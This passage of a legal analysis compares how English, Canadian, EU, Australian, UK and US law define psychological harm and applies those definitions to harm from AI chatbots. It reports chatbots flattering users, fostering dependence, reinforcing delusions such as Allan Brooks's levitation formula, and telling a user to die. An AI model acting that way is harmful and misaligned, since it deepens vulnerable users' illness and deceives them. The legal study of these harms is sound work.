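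The presumption about typical damage may not help chatbot users much at first. The European Union expects courts to decide what is typical mainly from similar cases, and Moen's review found no judgment holding a chatbot company liable for an injury. The rule on technical complexity looks more useful, since a recital gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

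Whether the Directive covers a chatbot's messages is less certain. It treats software as a product but not information, and its recitals exclude the content of media files and e-books. If a chatbot encouraged a delusion, the company could argue that the user's complaint was about information, like a reader's complaint about a book. The user could reply that the software composed the messages for that user as it ran, and the Directive accepts that software can cause damage "through its execution". The user's argument seems stronger if the complaint is about the system's design, such as a tendency to agree with everything, rather than a single false statement. The Directive is too new for any court to have decided the point.

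Directive (EU) 2024/2853 applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products marketed after that date, and the old directive of 1985 continued to apply only to those marketed before it, so neither would have covered a product launched on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

A chatbot launched earlier stays under the old rules until somebody substantially modifies it. An update or an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification. Unless product-safety rules set another test, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk. An update that turned a homework assistant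 into a romantic companion would probably qualify, but one that only made it faster would not.

National parliaments also have to turn the Directive into law, because a directive can't by itself impose duties on a private company. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from less than four months before the deadline, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more countries had drafts, and five, including Spain, had made no known progress. *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026), a notice from Sweden's parliament, reported in November that a committee supported a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline. Users' rights may therefore depend for a while on where they live, even though the Directive gives countries almost no freedom to change the definition of damage.

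### Serious distress and ordinary distress in Australia

Australian federal law excludes much the same emotions as Chan-Fook but does not require a diagnosis. The dictionary in the Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2026) defines harm to a person's mental health as including "significant psychological harm" but not "mere ordinary emotional reactions such as those of only distress, grief, fear or anger". The harm can be temporary. The Code separately defines "serious harm" as harm that endangers life or is significant and longstanding, though prosecutors can rely on the cumulative effect of several harms.

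Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* excludes the same ordinary reactions, including distress, but its definition of serious harm to mental health covers "serious distress" as well as "serious psychological harm". The words "mere", "ordinary" and "only" in the exclusion presumably mean that distress counts once it is bad enough. Hobhouse had ruled out that approach in Chan-Fook.

Chloe's two-hour panic attack could well be serious distress, since the Act covers temporary harm. Dev's irritation clearly isn't. The woman grieving for her altered companion is a harder case. The Act lists grief as an ordinary reaction, but after several months someone could reasonably describe her state as serious distress, and the definition leaves that judgment to whoever applies it.

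The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, often applies this test and can order a service to remove abuse aimed at an adult. An ordinary reasonable person would have to conclude that someone probably intended the material to cause serious harm to a particular Australian adult. A reasonable person in the target's position would also have to regard it as menacing, harassing or offensive. Although nobody needs to have suffered harm, the Australian Government's *Current legislation* describes this as a high threshold, in large part because of the intention requirement.

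The rules on cyberbullying of children cover material that was probably meant to affect a particular child and would be likely to seriously threaten, intimidate, harass or humiliate that child. They do not mention mental health. Serious humiliation is enough under these rules, although Martins's humiliation did not amount to bodily harm in Chan-Fook.

Neither scheme fits a chatbot well. An Australian adult who received a message like the one in which Gemini told a user to die might be seriously distressed, but it would be hard to find anyone who had intended to hurt them. The Commissioner would therefore probably never assess how serious the distress was.

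Australia also regulates chatbots through codes, which the Act allows industry bodies to develop and the Commissioner administers. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) examines the code for "designated internet services", a broad category of websites and apps. According to the Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), this category includes many chatbots. The code has applied since March 2026 and relies heavily on what Fraser and colleagues call "locks and blocks", which restrict who can use a service and what it can produce, especially to protect children. These rules depend on the type of content, such as sexual or self-harm material, so a company must act even if no one has measured a user's distress.

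Fraser and colleagues praise the code's restrictions and accountability provisions, but want it to do more about harmful relationships between users and chatbots. Rules about content are weak here because a user can become dependent through thousands of affectionate messages, none of which a moderator would remove.

The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a draft dated 7 September, would repeal these industry codes and require online services to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". This would take effect twelve months after the bill became law. The draft follows an official review that, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026), concluded that the existing rules had not kept pace with changes online.

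The draft's definition of "harm" refers to a section that explains what can cause harm (material, conduct or a combination of them) but not what harm is. Most of the duty depends on lists of material that services must protect people from. For example, services must protect everyone from material that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must also protect children from material that encourages disordered eating. A minister could add anything that "may cause serious harm".

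The draft also deems certain design features to have "negative behavioural impacts", so the regulator would not have to prove that they affected anyone. Social media services would have to switch these features off for children under 16. The list, clearly written with social media in mind, includes endless feeds and personalised recommendations but not simulated affection or memory of earlier conversations, which are more typical of companion chatbots.

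Chatbots would still come under the general duty if they counted as designated internet services. The draft exempts lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults", but this presumably would not cover conversations with a chatbot, because a chatbot is not a person.

Fraser and colleagues recommend an open-ended duty of care for companion chatbots because they think rules about specific risks don't address the power companies gain from controlling people's intimate relationships. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) agrees that a general duty adapts better than separate rules for each harm, but points out that the draft's definition of a safe environment narrows that duty considerably. Companies would find a list of specific harms easier to follow, but an open-ended duty would be more likely to cover harms that nobody anticipated.

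### Harm with little or no definition

The British Parliament set a much lower threshold in the Online Safety Act 2023. Section 179 makes it an offence to send a knowingly false message, without reasonable excuse, intending it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience. The Act does not define "non-trivial". The term resembles Chan-Fook's minimum for actual bodily harm, but the Act does not also require a clinical condition. A hoax meant to terrify someone for one night could plausibly qualify.

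Prosecutors do not have to show that the message harmed anybody, but they must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the sender knew it was false and intended it to cause harm. These requirements exclude most of the cases that such a loose definition would otherwise cover. Only a person can commit the offence, so a chatbot cannot. A developer whose chatbot invents a frightening diagnosis would usually not be guilty either, because developers usually neither know about such a message nor want to hurt the user. A person who used a chatbot to write a malicious hoax could still be guilty.

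The same Act elsewhere defines harm simply as physical or psychological harm. Its duties to protect children cover some kinds of content that present a material risk of significant harm to "an appreciable number of children". Because this threshold concerns a population, a regulator can apply it without diagnosing any child. However, the Act gives no figure for "appreciable" either.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". The ban covers techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and lead them to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. The Act's recitals mention effects on psychological health. Under the European Commission's guidelines, whether harm is significant depends partly on its severity, duration and reversibility, and on the victim's vulnerability.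 The threshold therefore depends on both severity and context, and does not require a diagnosis.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the ban covers harm that accumulates over time but doubts it will prevent harm from long conversations with chatbots. A chatbot could reinforce a user's low mood for months through exchanges that each seem insignificant. Krook also thinks the Act relies too much on telling people they are talking to a machine, because users can become attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is, and some evidence suggests that such labels increase their trust.

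The ban's other requirements are probably harder to meet than "significant harm". Months of worsening depression would surely be significant, but a regulator would also have to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique and a decision that the technique changed. Someone who becomes more depressed may not have made any such decision. The ban fits better if a chatbot persuades a user to stop taking medication.

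The AI Act also requires some companies to report "serious incidents", which include a death or "serious harm to a person's health". The harm must have already happened. The definition does not mention mental health, although the code of practice for the most powerful general-purpose models covers both mental and physical health. The reporting duty applies to providers of those models and of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Fraser and colleagues note that lawmakers had treated companion chatbots as a low-risk use of AI, subject only to basic transparency rules. A small company running a companion app on another firm's model may therefore have no duty under the Act to report a user's breakdown, so official incident counts may be incomplete.

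### Duties triggered by a product or a warning sign

New York and California avoided defining psychological harm by regulating a type of product. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. California's, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots "capable of meeting a user's social needs", with exceptions such as customer-service bots. Because a chatbot can meet social needs without being designed to, California's definition may cover some general assistants that New York's does not.

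In New York, companies must tell users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Both states also require a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services. A company can break these rules without harming any user.

New York's attorney general enforces that state's law and has to prove only that a company failed to comply. California also allows private lawsuits by people who have suffered an "injury in fact" because of a violation. American courts use that phrase for any concrete harm that entitles a person to sue, which is far broader than a recognised psychiatric illness. A person therefore needs an injury to sue, although the company's duty does not depend on one.

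The duty to respond to suicidal thoughts has its own threshold, since someone must decide which messages trigger it. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, object that both laws capture only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and miss distress that emerges indirectly and gradually. For their experiment, they worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks and gives five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. No single hint was meant to amount to a crisis, but together they were cause for concern. The researchers put the hints in one message or spread them through the conversation, then compared the replies of six AI models with the responses the support workers wanted.

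Four of the models, including GPT-5.5, met the standard in 26 to 59 per cent of conversations when the hints came in one message, but in only 3 to 6 per cent when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better, meeting it in 68 to 97 per cent of conversations with hints in one message and 59 to 87 per cent with hints spread out. The experiment used only scripted user messages and did not test compliance with either state's law. But a company could fully comply with a rule about explicit suicidal statements and still fail many of the people in conversations like these.

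The UK's Online Safety Act also created an offence of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors need not prove that anyone injured themselves. In England and Wales, however, "serious self-harm" means self-harm amounting to grievous bodily harm, so the law still uses the 1861 Act's categories to describe what the defendant encouraged. Several smaller acts of self-harm can together meet this threshold. As with false messages, a person must have acted with intent, so a chatbot's encouragement would not normally be enough by itself.

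A duty on the company could cover the same encouragement without requiring proof of intent. In November 2026, Peart and colleagues reported that the Online Safety Act now applied to generative AI services, but that its narrow definitions had so far excluded general-purpose assistants. If Parliament closes this gap, the companies that provide these assistants will have to address content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm.

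The Canadian government took a similar approach in a digital safety bill it introduced in June. Reuters' *Canada introduces legislation to ban social media for children under 16* (2026) reports that a new regulator would set safety standards for AI chatbots, and that companies that failed to comply could face penalties of 3 per cent of global revenue or C$10 million, whichever was greater. The regulator could regulate chatbots without deciding whether a user's distress was "more than merely transient or trifling".

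### What legislators gained by leaving the criminal model

The clearest benefit is that authorities can act before anyone is hurt. The Australian Government's draft, for example, would require companies to assess the likelihood and severity of foreseeable risks every year and before any change that could introduce new ones.

Evidence that a company had no procedure for suicidal users is also easier to obtain than evidence of psychological injury. New York's attorney general needs mainly the company's own records, and no user has to hand over medical notes or testify about a breakdown. Prosecutors in R v D, by contrast, needed experts to reconstruct a dead woman's state of mind in order to prove her injury.

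Legislators could also choose a looser definition of harm because they limited their laws in other ways. The false-communications offence accepts "non-trivial" harm but requires intent. New York's law does not require harm, but it imposes fairly modest duties on companies. The Product Liability Directive, which can hold a company liable without fault, still requires a diagnosis. Anyone who borrows one of these definitions should check what else limited the original law. Without the intent requirement, "non-trivial psychological harm" would cover many ordinary conversations, including some in which a chatbot gave a user accurate bad news.

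Compliance with a law that regulates products and content shows little about whether users are well. A company might display every required reminder and refer every suicidal user to a helpline while other users became delusional or dependent on its chatbot. To find out whether this was happening, the company would need a definition of psychological harm, and most of these laws do not give one that two people could apply consistently.

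| Provision | Key wording | Diagnosis needed? | Actual harm needed? | Does it cover chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive, Article 6 | "medically recognised damage to psychological health" | In effect, yes | Yes | Yes, as software, but its messages might count as information |
| Australian Criminal Code, dictionary | "significant psychological harm", but not "mere ordinary emotional reactions" | No | Depends on the offence | Only through a person's or company's crime |
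| Australian Online Safety Act, adult abuse | "serious psychological harm" or "serious distress" | No | No, probable intent to cause it is enough | Rarely, because someone must probably have intended harm |
| Australian code for designated internet services | Types of content, such as self-harm material | No | No | Yes, many |
| Australian draft duty of care | Lists of harmful material and design features | No | No | Yes, many, if it becomes law |
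| UK Online Safety Act, section 179 | "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" | No | No, but the sender must intend it | Only when a person uses one to commit the offence |
| UK Online Safety Act, section 184 | "serious self-harm" | No | No, but the person must intend to encourage or assist it | Only when a person uses one to commit the offence |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | "significant harm" | No | No, if harm is reasonably likely | Yes, if the system manipulates or deceives |
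| EU AI Act, serious incidents | "serious harm to a person's health" | Not stated | Yes | Mainly high-risk systems and the most powerful models |
| New York companion law | "suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm" | No | No | Yes, if designed to simulate a relationship |
| California companion law | "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm" | No | Only for a private lawsuit | Yes, if capable of meeting social needs |

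## How harm from a chatbot differs from assault

In Chan-Fook, the Court of Appeal called bodily harm "an element of aggravation" because section 47 applies only to someone who has already committed an assault. The injury makes the crime more serious but does not turn innocent behaviour into a crime. A court that sets the threshold too low therefore punishes a guilty person too heavily. Daniel Merasty, for example, was guilty of assault however the judges classified the other man's injuries.

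Assault is wrong even when it causes no psychological harm, but most conversations with a chatbot involve no such underlying wrong. If a stranger punched Ben and he lost sleep for three weeks, the lost sleep would make a wrongful act worse. But Ben might lose the same sleep because a chatbot told him, accurately and politely, to have a lump examined. If a low threshold counts that lost sleep as harm, and harm alone makes conduct wrongful, then the company wronged Ben by giving him good advice.

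The law of assault can tolerate a low threshold for psychological harm because the assault must be proved first, which excludes most innocent behaviour. If 100 people have upsetting encounters with strangers and ten of those strangers committed an assault, at most ten can face the more serious charge, however low the threshold. But if 100 people have upsetting conversations with a chatbot and nobody asks whether the chatbot did anything wrong, the same threshold could class all 100 conversations as harmful.

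Even with a higher threshold for harm, somebody would have to judge the conduct separately from its effects. Accurate news of a terminal illness can cause a severe depression that meets any test of harm, while a chatbot that encourages a teenager to starve herself may do no lasting damage.

### Text on a screen and the fear of violence

An assault in England requires force or the fear of immediate force, though words can be enough to cause that fear. According to LawTeacher's *R v Constanza*, the court upheld a stalker's conviction because his victim feared violence "at some time not excluding the immediate future". He lived near her and had delivered his latest letters to her house. According to The Independent's law report *Regina v Burstow; Regina v Ireland*, silent telephone calls can also be an assault, but Lord Slynn noted that the House of Lords did not have to decide how immediate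 the feared violence must be.

A chatbot has no body, so it can't physically attack anyone. The user whom Gemini told to die had good reason to be shaken, but little reason to expect violence from Gemini. A chatbot could make someone fear violence from other people, for instance by telling them that a gang was on its way. Even then, a prosecutor would have to show that a person meant to frighten the user or knew that the text might.

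The more serious English offences don't have this limit. In the House of Lords' *Regina v. Burstow; Regina v. Ireland* (1997), Lord Steyn rejected the argument by Burstow's lawyers that nobody could "inflict" grievous bodily harm under section 20 without physical violence. He agreed with the Court of Appeal that it was "not straining language" to speak of inflicting psychiatric injury. LawProf's *R v Ireland [1998] AC 147* quotes his conclusion that "cause" and "inflict" may be interchangeable in a criminal case.

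This produces an odd result for text. Section 20 could apply without an assault if a person's messages caused a very severe depressive illness, but section 47 could not apply if the illness were milder, because section 47 requires an assault.

Canada's offence of unlawfully causing bodily harm does not require an assault, but the Supreme Court of Canada held in *R. v. DeSousa* (1992) that "unlawfully" means the accused must have committed another federal or provincial offence. That offence must have a sufficient causal connection to the harm, and it cannot be one of absolute liability, which requires no fault. Running a chatbot is not an offence, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company committed one in the way it ran the chatbot.

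Criminal negligence looks more promising, because it requires neither an assault nor another offence. Under sections 219 and 221 of the Criminal Code, a person commits it by causing bodily harm through an act, or a failure to perform a legal duty, that shows "wanton or reckless disregard" for other people's lives or safety. A company that knew its product was making users psychotic and changed nothing might meet that standard, though an ordinary design mistake would not.

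The type of conduct affects liability but not the definition of harm. The woman Burstow harassed would have had the same depressive illness even if the law had required physical violence and the court had acquitted him.

### Fault without a mind

In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, a study of American law, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argue that AI has no state of mind and that looking for one is largely fruitless. A bill summary from the Missouri House of Representatives likewise describes an AI system as incapable of bearing fault, and leaves liability with the people or companies that control it.

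A Florida investigation shows how the question of responsibility can shift from a chatbot to the company that makes it. In April 2026, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University, after prosecutors reviewed the suspected gunman's chats with ChatGPT. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder", he said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI maintained that the bot was "not responsible", according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026).

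ChatGPT is not a person, and by September Uthmeier was asking about executives instead. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) quotes his questions about what they had designed, what they had intended and how much they had known. He also wanted a new law, described in CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, that would make a company liable if it owns, controls or distributes an AI product that takes part in a crime. That might make it easier to prosecute a company over a shooting, but it would rarely help a user who became depressed, because there would usually be no crime.

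The existing offences differ in how much a defendant must have foreseen.

| Offence | Conduct | Fault | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, section 47 | Assault or battery | Intending the force or the fear of it, or foreseeing the risk of it | Actual bodily harm |
| England, section 20 | Inflicting harm, with or without force | Intending or foreseeing some bodily harm | Really serious harm |
| England, section 18 | Causing harm by any means | Intending really serious harm | Really serious harm |
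| Canada, section 267 | Assault | Intending the assault, where a reasonable person would have foreseen bodily harm | Bodily harm |
| Canada, section 269 | Another offence | The fault that offence requires, where a reasonable person would have foreseen bodily harm | Bodily harm |
| Canada, section 221 | An act, or failure to perform a legal duty | Wanton or reckless disregard for lives or safety | Bodily harm |

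Section 47 requires no foresight of injury. In R v Savage (1991), a woman threw beer over another woman and the glass cut her victim. The House of Lords held that the prosecution did not have to prove she had foreseen any injury. The rule is defensible because throwing the beer was already an assault. Holding a conversation is not a wrong, so a similar rule for chatbots would make companies liable for unexpected injuries caused by behaviour that nobody objected to.

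The other English offences require that the defendant intended or foresaw harm, which raises the question of whose harm a chatbot company must have intended or foreseen. Henderson and colleagues point out that an American court would have to decide whether a company must have known that its chatbot might contribute to deaths in general, or that it endangered a particular person. A company with millions of users may be confident that a few of them will become ill but not know which ones.

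The Alberta Court of Appeal's *R v Barton* (2024) describes a reckless person as someone who knows of a risk and persists despite it. That description alone would make every car manufacturer reckless, since they all know that some drivers will die. English courts also ask whether it was unreasonable to take the risk, so a product's benefits matter. A company's inaction is much harder to defend if its own systems have flagged one user's messages as increasingly delusional.

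The Burstow case does not help answer this question. Burstow pleaded guilty, and Lord Steyn noted that neither appeal raised an issue about the defendant's state of mind.

Henderson and colleagues also point out that when a company corrects its model's harmful replies, it creates evidence that it knew about them, which gives it a reason not to correct them. Courts can reduce this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and in a negligence case the corrections may show that the company took reasonable care. Incident logs raise the same problem. If the threshold for recording an incident is low, the log fills up quickly, and each entry could help a claimant show that the company foresaw harm. Companies therefore have a motive to set the threshold high or keep no log.

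Fault, like foreseeability in Mustapha's case, affects only liability.

### One blow and months of messages

An assault usually takes moments, while a chatbot may affect someone over hundreds of exchanges. English law faced a similar problem with stalking. Parliament passed the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 because earlier law had failed in several high-profile cases (Card and Molloy, 2016, *Protection from harassment or stalking*). The Act punishes a "course of conduct", so a court can judge the pattern even if each call or visit would be trivial by itself.

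One way to meet the harm threshold for the aggravated stalking offence in section 4A is to cause "serious alarm or distress" that has a substantial adverse effect on the victim's usual day-to-day activities. No diagnosis is necessary, and the defendant need not have foreseen the effect as long as he ought to have known about it. English criminal law therefore already combines a severity threshold with a functional one for harm that builds up over time.

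In *R v Trevor Tanner* (2024), the Court of Appeal read this test closely. Tanner had several convictions for harassing his ex-wife, who had moved away to escape him. In February 2023, police found two tracking devices under her car. In a written statement, she described panic, nightmares and constant fear, and said she had moved house again and changed her car. But the prosecution closed its case without putting any of this before the jury. The jurors had mainly heard that she was terrified of him, and had once seen what she thought was his car and mentioned it to her sister.

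The trial judge let the case continue, and the jury convicted. The Court of Appeal replaced the conviction with one for basic stalking and imposed five months in prison. It held that a jury could not reasonably treat a trip to the police station to have the car examined as a substantial effect on daily life. It was also very reluctant to infer new distress from her long-standing fear. The prosecution needed evidence of what this course of conduct had done to her. An incident log likewise needs to link the recorded change to the period of chatbot use, particularly for users who were already anxious.

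Tanner still went down as a stalker because the basic offence remained, so here too the harm served only to aggravate a wrong.

The offence of controlling or coercive behaviour, in section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, is closer to what D's wife described in her diary. It covers repeated or continuous behaviour that has a serious effect on the victim. The effect can be fear of violence on at least two occasions or, as with stalking, serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts daily life. Parliament created the offence nine years after the prosecution in R v D failed for lack of a diagnosis.

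The offence applies only to people who are "personally connected", such as partners, former partners and relatives, and a chatbot is not a person. A companion chatbot can still sound much like a controlling partner, for example by telling a user that her friends don't understand her or acting hurt when she logs off. But this resemblance can mislead, because a controlling husband can read his wife's messages, take her bank card and hit her, and she may have nowhere else to go. The user can usually close the app, though someone who is badly dependent on it may find that very hard.

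A definition of harm written for a single blow encourages people to ask whether each chatbot message caused an injury, and often no single message did. In stalking and coercive-control cases, courts consider the victim's life over the whole period, and a definition of harm from chatbots should require the same.

### Choosing the product and benefiting from it

Unlike stalking victims, who try to get away, chatbot users start the conversation themselves. That choice is relevant, but the criminal law on consent is a poor guide to how much it should matter.

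Since *Donovan*, consent has not been a defence to violence that amounts to bodily harm. *R v Barton* cites a later English test, under which consent fails if "bodily harm is intended and/or caused". Courts make exceptions for activities such as surgery and sport. A low threshold for harm in assault therefore also reduces what people can consent to. If the same rule applied to chatbots and a novelist was miserable for a fortnight after asking for a brutal critique of her manuscript, her consent to the critique would be invalid, though few people would want the law to protect her from it.

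However, agreeing to use a product does not mean agreeing to be injured by it. Henderson and colleagues examine ChatGPT's warnings that it may produce inaccurate information, and suspect that many users dismiss them as boilerplate. One of the researchers saw only a single line in small type after months of use. A warning about factual mistakes also does not mention mania or dependence, so a user who knows that a chatbot gets dates wrong has not accepted the risk that it will encourage his delusions.

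A chatbot can also help the person it harms, and it is better to record the loss of function and the benefit separately than to subtract one from the other. Suppose a widower's companion chatbot relieves his loneliness, but he stays up all night talking to it and loses his job. Someone who subtracted the benefit might record no harm. Loneliness and employment also have no common unit, and two coders would be unlikely to weigh them alike. Doctors similarly record a wound infection after an operation that saved the patient's life.

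Once the question of harm is settled, consent and benefit affect only liability. They help show whether a company acted reasonably, as does its response to a crisis. PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* reports OpenAI's statement that its models had repeatedly encouraged the people involved to seek real-world support. If that is true, it is evidence in the company's favour, but it does not reduce any injury.

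### Existing illness and the thin-skull rule

Many heavy users of chatbots were unwell before they started. The thin-skull rule, which protects unusually vulnerable victims, covers mental as well as physical weaknesses. *Homicide Offences*, a chapter of a Canadian criminal law textbook, describes a case in which the victim's "thin skull" was heart disease and anxiety that may have led to a heart attack.

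The chapter also explains that the accused's act need only have contributed to the death in more than a minimal way. In *R v Cribbin*, the Ontario Court of Appeal held that this low causal test and the thin-skull rule were compatible with the constitutional ban on punishing the morally innocent, because manslaughter also requires an unlawful and dangerous act and a risk of bodily harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. The Supreme Court of Canada had already decided in *Creighton*, where the accused injected a companion with cocaine and she died, that the risk of bodily harm had to be foreseeable but death did not.

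The assault rules are severe, but they apply to people who acted unlawfully, whereas a company may lawfully offer conversation. If the rules' low test for causation were applied to chatbots without requiring an unlawful act, it would cover almost any long conversation that came before a breakdown. In negligence, the thin-skull rule helps only a claimant who has already proved carelessness and passed the foreseeability test, which the claimant in Mustapha failed.

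The rule also assumes that the defendant's act harmed the victim, which is often disputed in chatbot cases. A man who is becoming depressed may start talking to a chatbot at night because he can't sleep. If he is worse two months later, the conversations may have deepened his depression, the illness may have taken its usual course, or the conversations may have slowed his decline. His transcript could look much the same in all three cases.

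Canadian civil courts have a companion rule for people who were already getting worse. In Athey v Leonati (1996), the Supreme Court distinguished a thin skull from a "crumbling skull", for which a defendant must compensate only the extra damage and not a decline that would have happened anyway. For the depressed man, the extra damage is the difference between his present condition and the one he would probably have reached without the chatbot. A court is right to ask about that difference, though nobody can observe how he would have been without the chatbot.

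The thin-skull rule concerns liability, but it is also relevant to defining harm. A definition should not exclude harm to a person just because most users would have been unaffected. It should also count the worsening of an existing illness, or it will miss many of the users at greatest risk.

### Suicide as the victim's own act

Any sensible definition of harm includes suicide, so the dispute is entirely about liability. The main obstacle to liability is that the victim performed the final act. In R v Kennedy (No 2) (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who handed over a prepared syringe of heroin was not guilty of manslaughter, because the victim, an adult, made a free and informed choice to inject himself. In Creighton, by contrast, the accused gave the injection himself.

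Suicide is often not a free choice in this sense, and R v D left that argument open. There was psychiatric evidence that the "overwhelming primary cause" of Mrs D's suicide was her husband's physical abuse on the last evening, which followed many such episodes. The trial judge thought the prosecution could have argued that the final blow was a "last straw" and played a significant part in her death. The prosecution expressly declined to argue this, apparently because it expected causation to be harder to prove that way.

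The Court of Appeal did not rule on the trial judge's view, but it said that unlawful violence against someone with "a fragile and vulnerable personality" could at least arguably be manslaughter if it was a material cause of her suicide. It also said that manslaughter could cover unlawful conduct that caused a recognised psychiatric illness which led to suicide, subject to proof of causation. The first remark doesn't mention a diagnosis. In the second, the illness both establishes the injury and helps to explain why the suicide was a result of the defendant's conduct and not an independent decision.

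Both remarks are about *unlawful* behaviour, so they don't help much against a chatbot company. A prosecutor who couldn't identify a crime in the conversation would have to rely on a form of manslaughter based on gross negligence. For companies, the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 requires a gross breach of a duty of care, not just carelessness that would justify damages, and senior management must have played a substantial part in the breach.

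American law has gone further in at least one case where a person died after words alone. In Commonwealth v Carter, as Henderson and colleagues recount, a young woman in Massachusetts pressed her boyfriend to kill himself and, when he hesitated, texted him to go through with it. The courts convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, finding that reckless speech can be enough. Henderson and colleagues doubt that other courts will follow, especially when the words came from an AI system. Carter knew whom she was texting and that he was wavering. Perhaps nobody at a chatbot company has read a given user's messages, which makes it much harder to prove that anyone there was reckless about that user's death.

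They add that causation can be hard to prove in all such cases, and cite the criticism that the present rules encourage defendants to portray the victim as unstable. The thin-skull rule is supposed to defeat that tactic, but it can't when the defendant argues that the victim's illness was the only cause of the harm.

### Borrowing the threshold without the offence

One could argue that these differences don't matter to a definition of harm. A broken wrist is the same injury whether it came from a fight or a fall, so a test for injury should work without the offence's other elements. Courts have moved such tests from one legal context to another before. In Chan-Fook, Hobhouse took the diagnostic threshold from negligence law, and in C.D. the Supreme Court of Canada used "bodily harm" to decide whether arson and dangerous driving were violent offences.

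The reply is largely right about the diagnostic and functional thresholds. A psychiatrist can diagnose depression without knowing who was to blame, and an employer can say that a woman stopped coming to work. The reply is less convincing about a bare severity threshold. In T.F., the assault helped the judge interpret the girl's feelings, but a coder who reads that a user felt "upset and scared" after a chat has no comparable event to help interpret those words.

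One way to test the reply is to keep the injury the same and change the conduct. Four students might each sleep badly for three weeks and miss most of their classes after using a chatbot. The chatbot repeatedly told the first that she was worthless, and it correctly told the second that his symptoms could be serious. The third was furious that it wouldn't write his dissertation, and the fourth stayed up every night playing an interactive story that she loved. A functional threshold treats all four the same, as it should, because they have lost the same sleep and class time. Anyone who wants to exclude the third student still accepts that he missed his classes, but objects to calling the chatbot's refusal wrong.

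An incident log can therefore use the threshold, provided that each entry also records what the chatbot did. A liability rule based on it would need something in place of the assault, such as a careless design or the breach of a specific legal duty. All four students would appear in the log, though a chatbot probably wronged only one of them.

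## Reported chatbot cases tested against each threshold

Many of the best-known claims that a chatbot damaged someone's mind are now before one judge in San Francisco. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the Superior Court of California there agreed on 3 February 2026 to manage twelve lawsuits against OpenAI together. By December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs don't have to satisfy English or Canadian law, but their allegations test the thresholds more realistically than Ana's bad night does.

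The plaintiffs' lawyers summarised the first eight cases in a memorandum to the Superior Court of California, but it is poor evidence of any user's medical condition. It attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all eight users, five of whom had died. The DSM-5-TR lists delusional disorder, which requires delusions lasting at least a month, but not an "AI-related" form of it. It would be surprising if eight people aged between 16 and 48 all had the same uncommon condition. The memorandum also lists wrongful-death claims for two plaintiffs who are alive, and gives one dead man's age as both 32 and 26.

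Other labels are no more precise. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers an October 2026 lawsuit over advice on treating a man's existing mental health struggles. "Crisis" could mean anything from a few frightening days to a psychotic episode, so the word alone is too vague to establish which thresholds he would meet.

The six cases below involve different kinds of harm, and one of them is not a lawsuit. They are not a representative sample of chatbot users or even of complaints, because people with minor grievances rarely find a lawyer and researchers tend to collect the worst outcomes. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025), for example, collects 18 reported cases, three each of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide.

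### Delusions with and without an earlier illness

Stokel-Walker's *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise* recounts a case from a New York Times investigation. Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Ontario in his late forties with no history of mental illness, spent more than 300 hours in conversation with chatbots. By then he was convinced he had discovered a mathematical formula that could power a levitation beam and a force-field vest. Even at 15 hours a day, 300 hours would take 20 days.

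Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. He alleges that ChatGPT urged him to warn computer security experts and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency, about the formula's dangers, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI, alleging unsafe product design*. He blames design changes that made the chatbot more affirming and let it use memories of earlier conversations to keep him engaged. Fortune (2025) reports that he also alleges financial harm, and that OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the seven suits filed that day. Stokel-Walker notes that OpenAI had acknowledged earlier that year that its model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though this was a general statement and not an admission about Brooks. His suit is one of the twelve in the February order.

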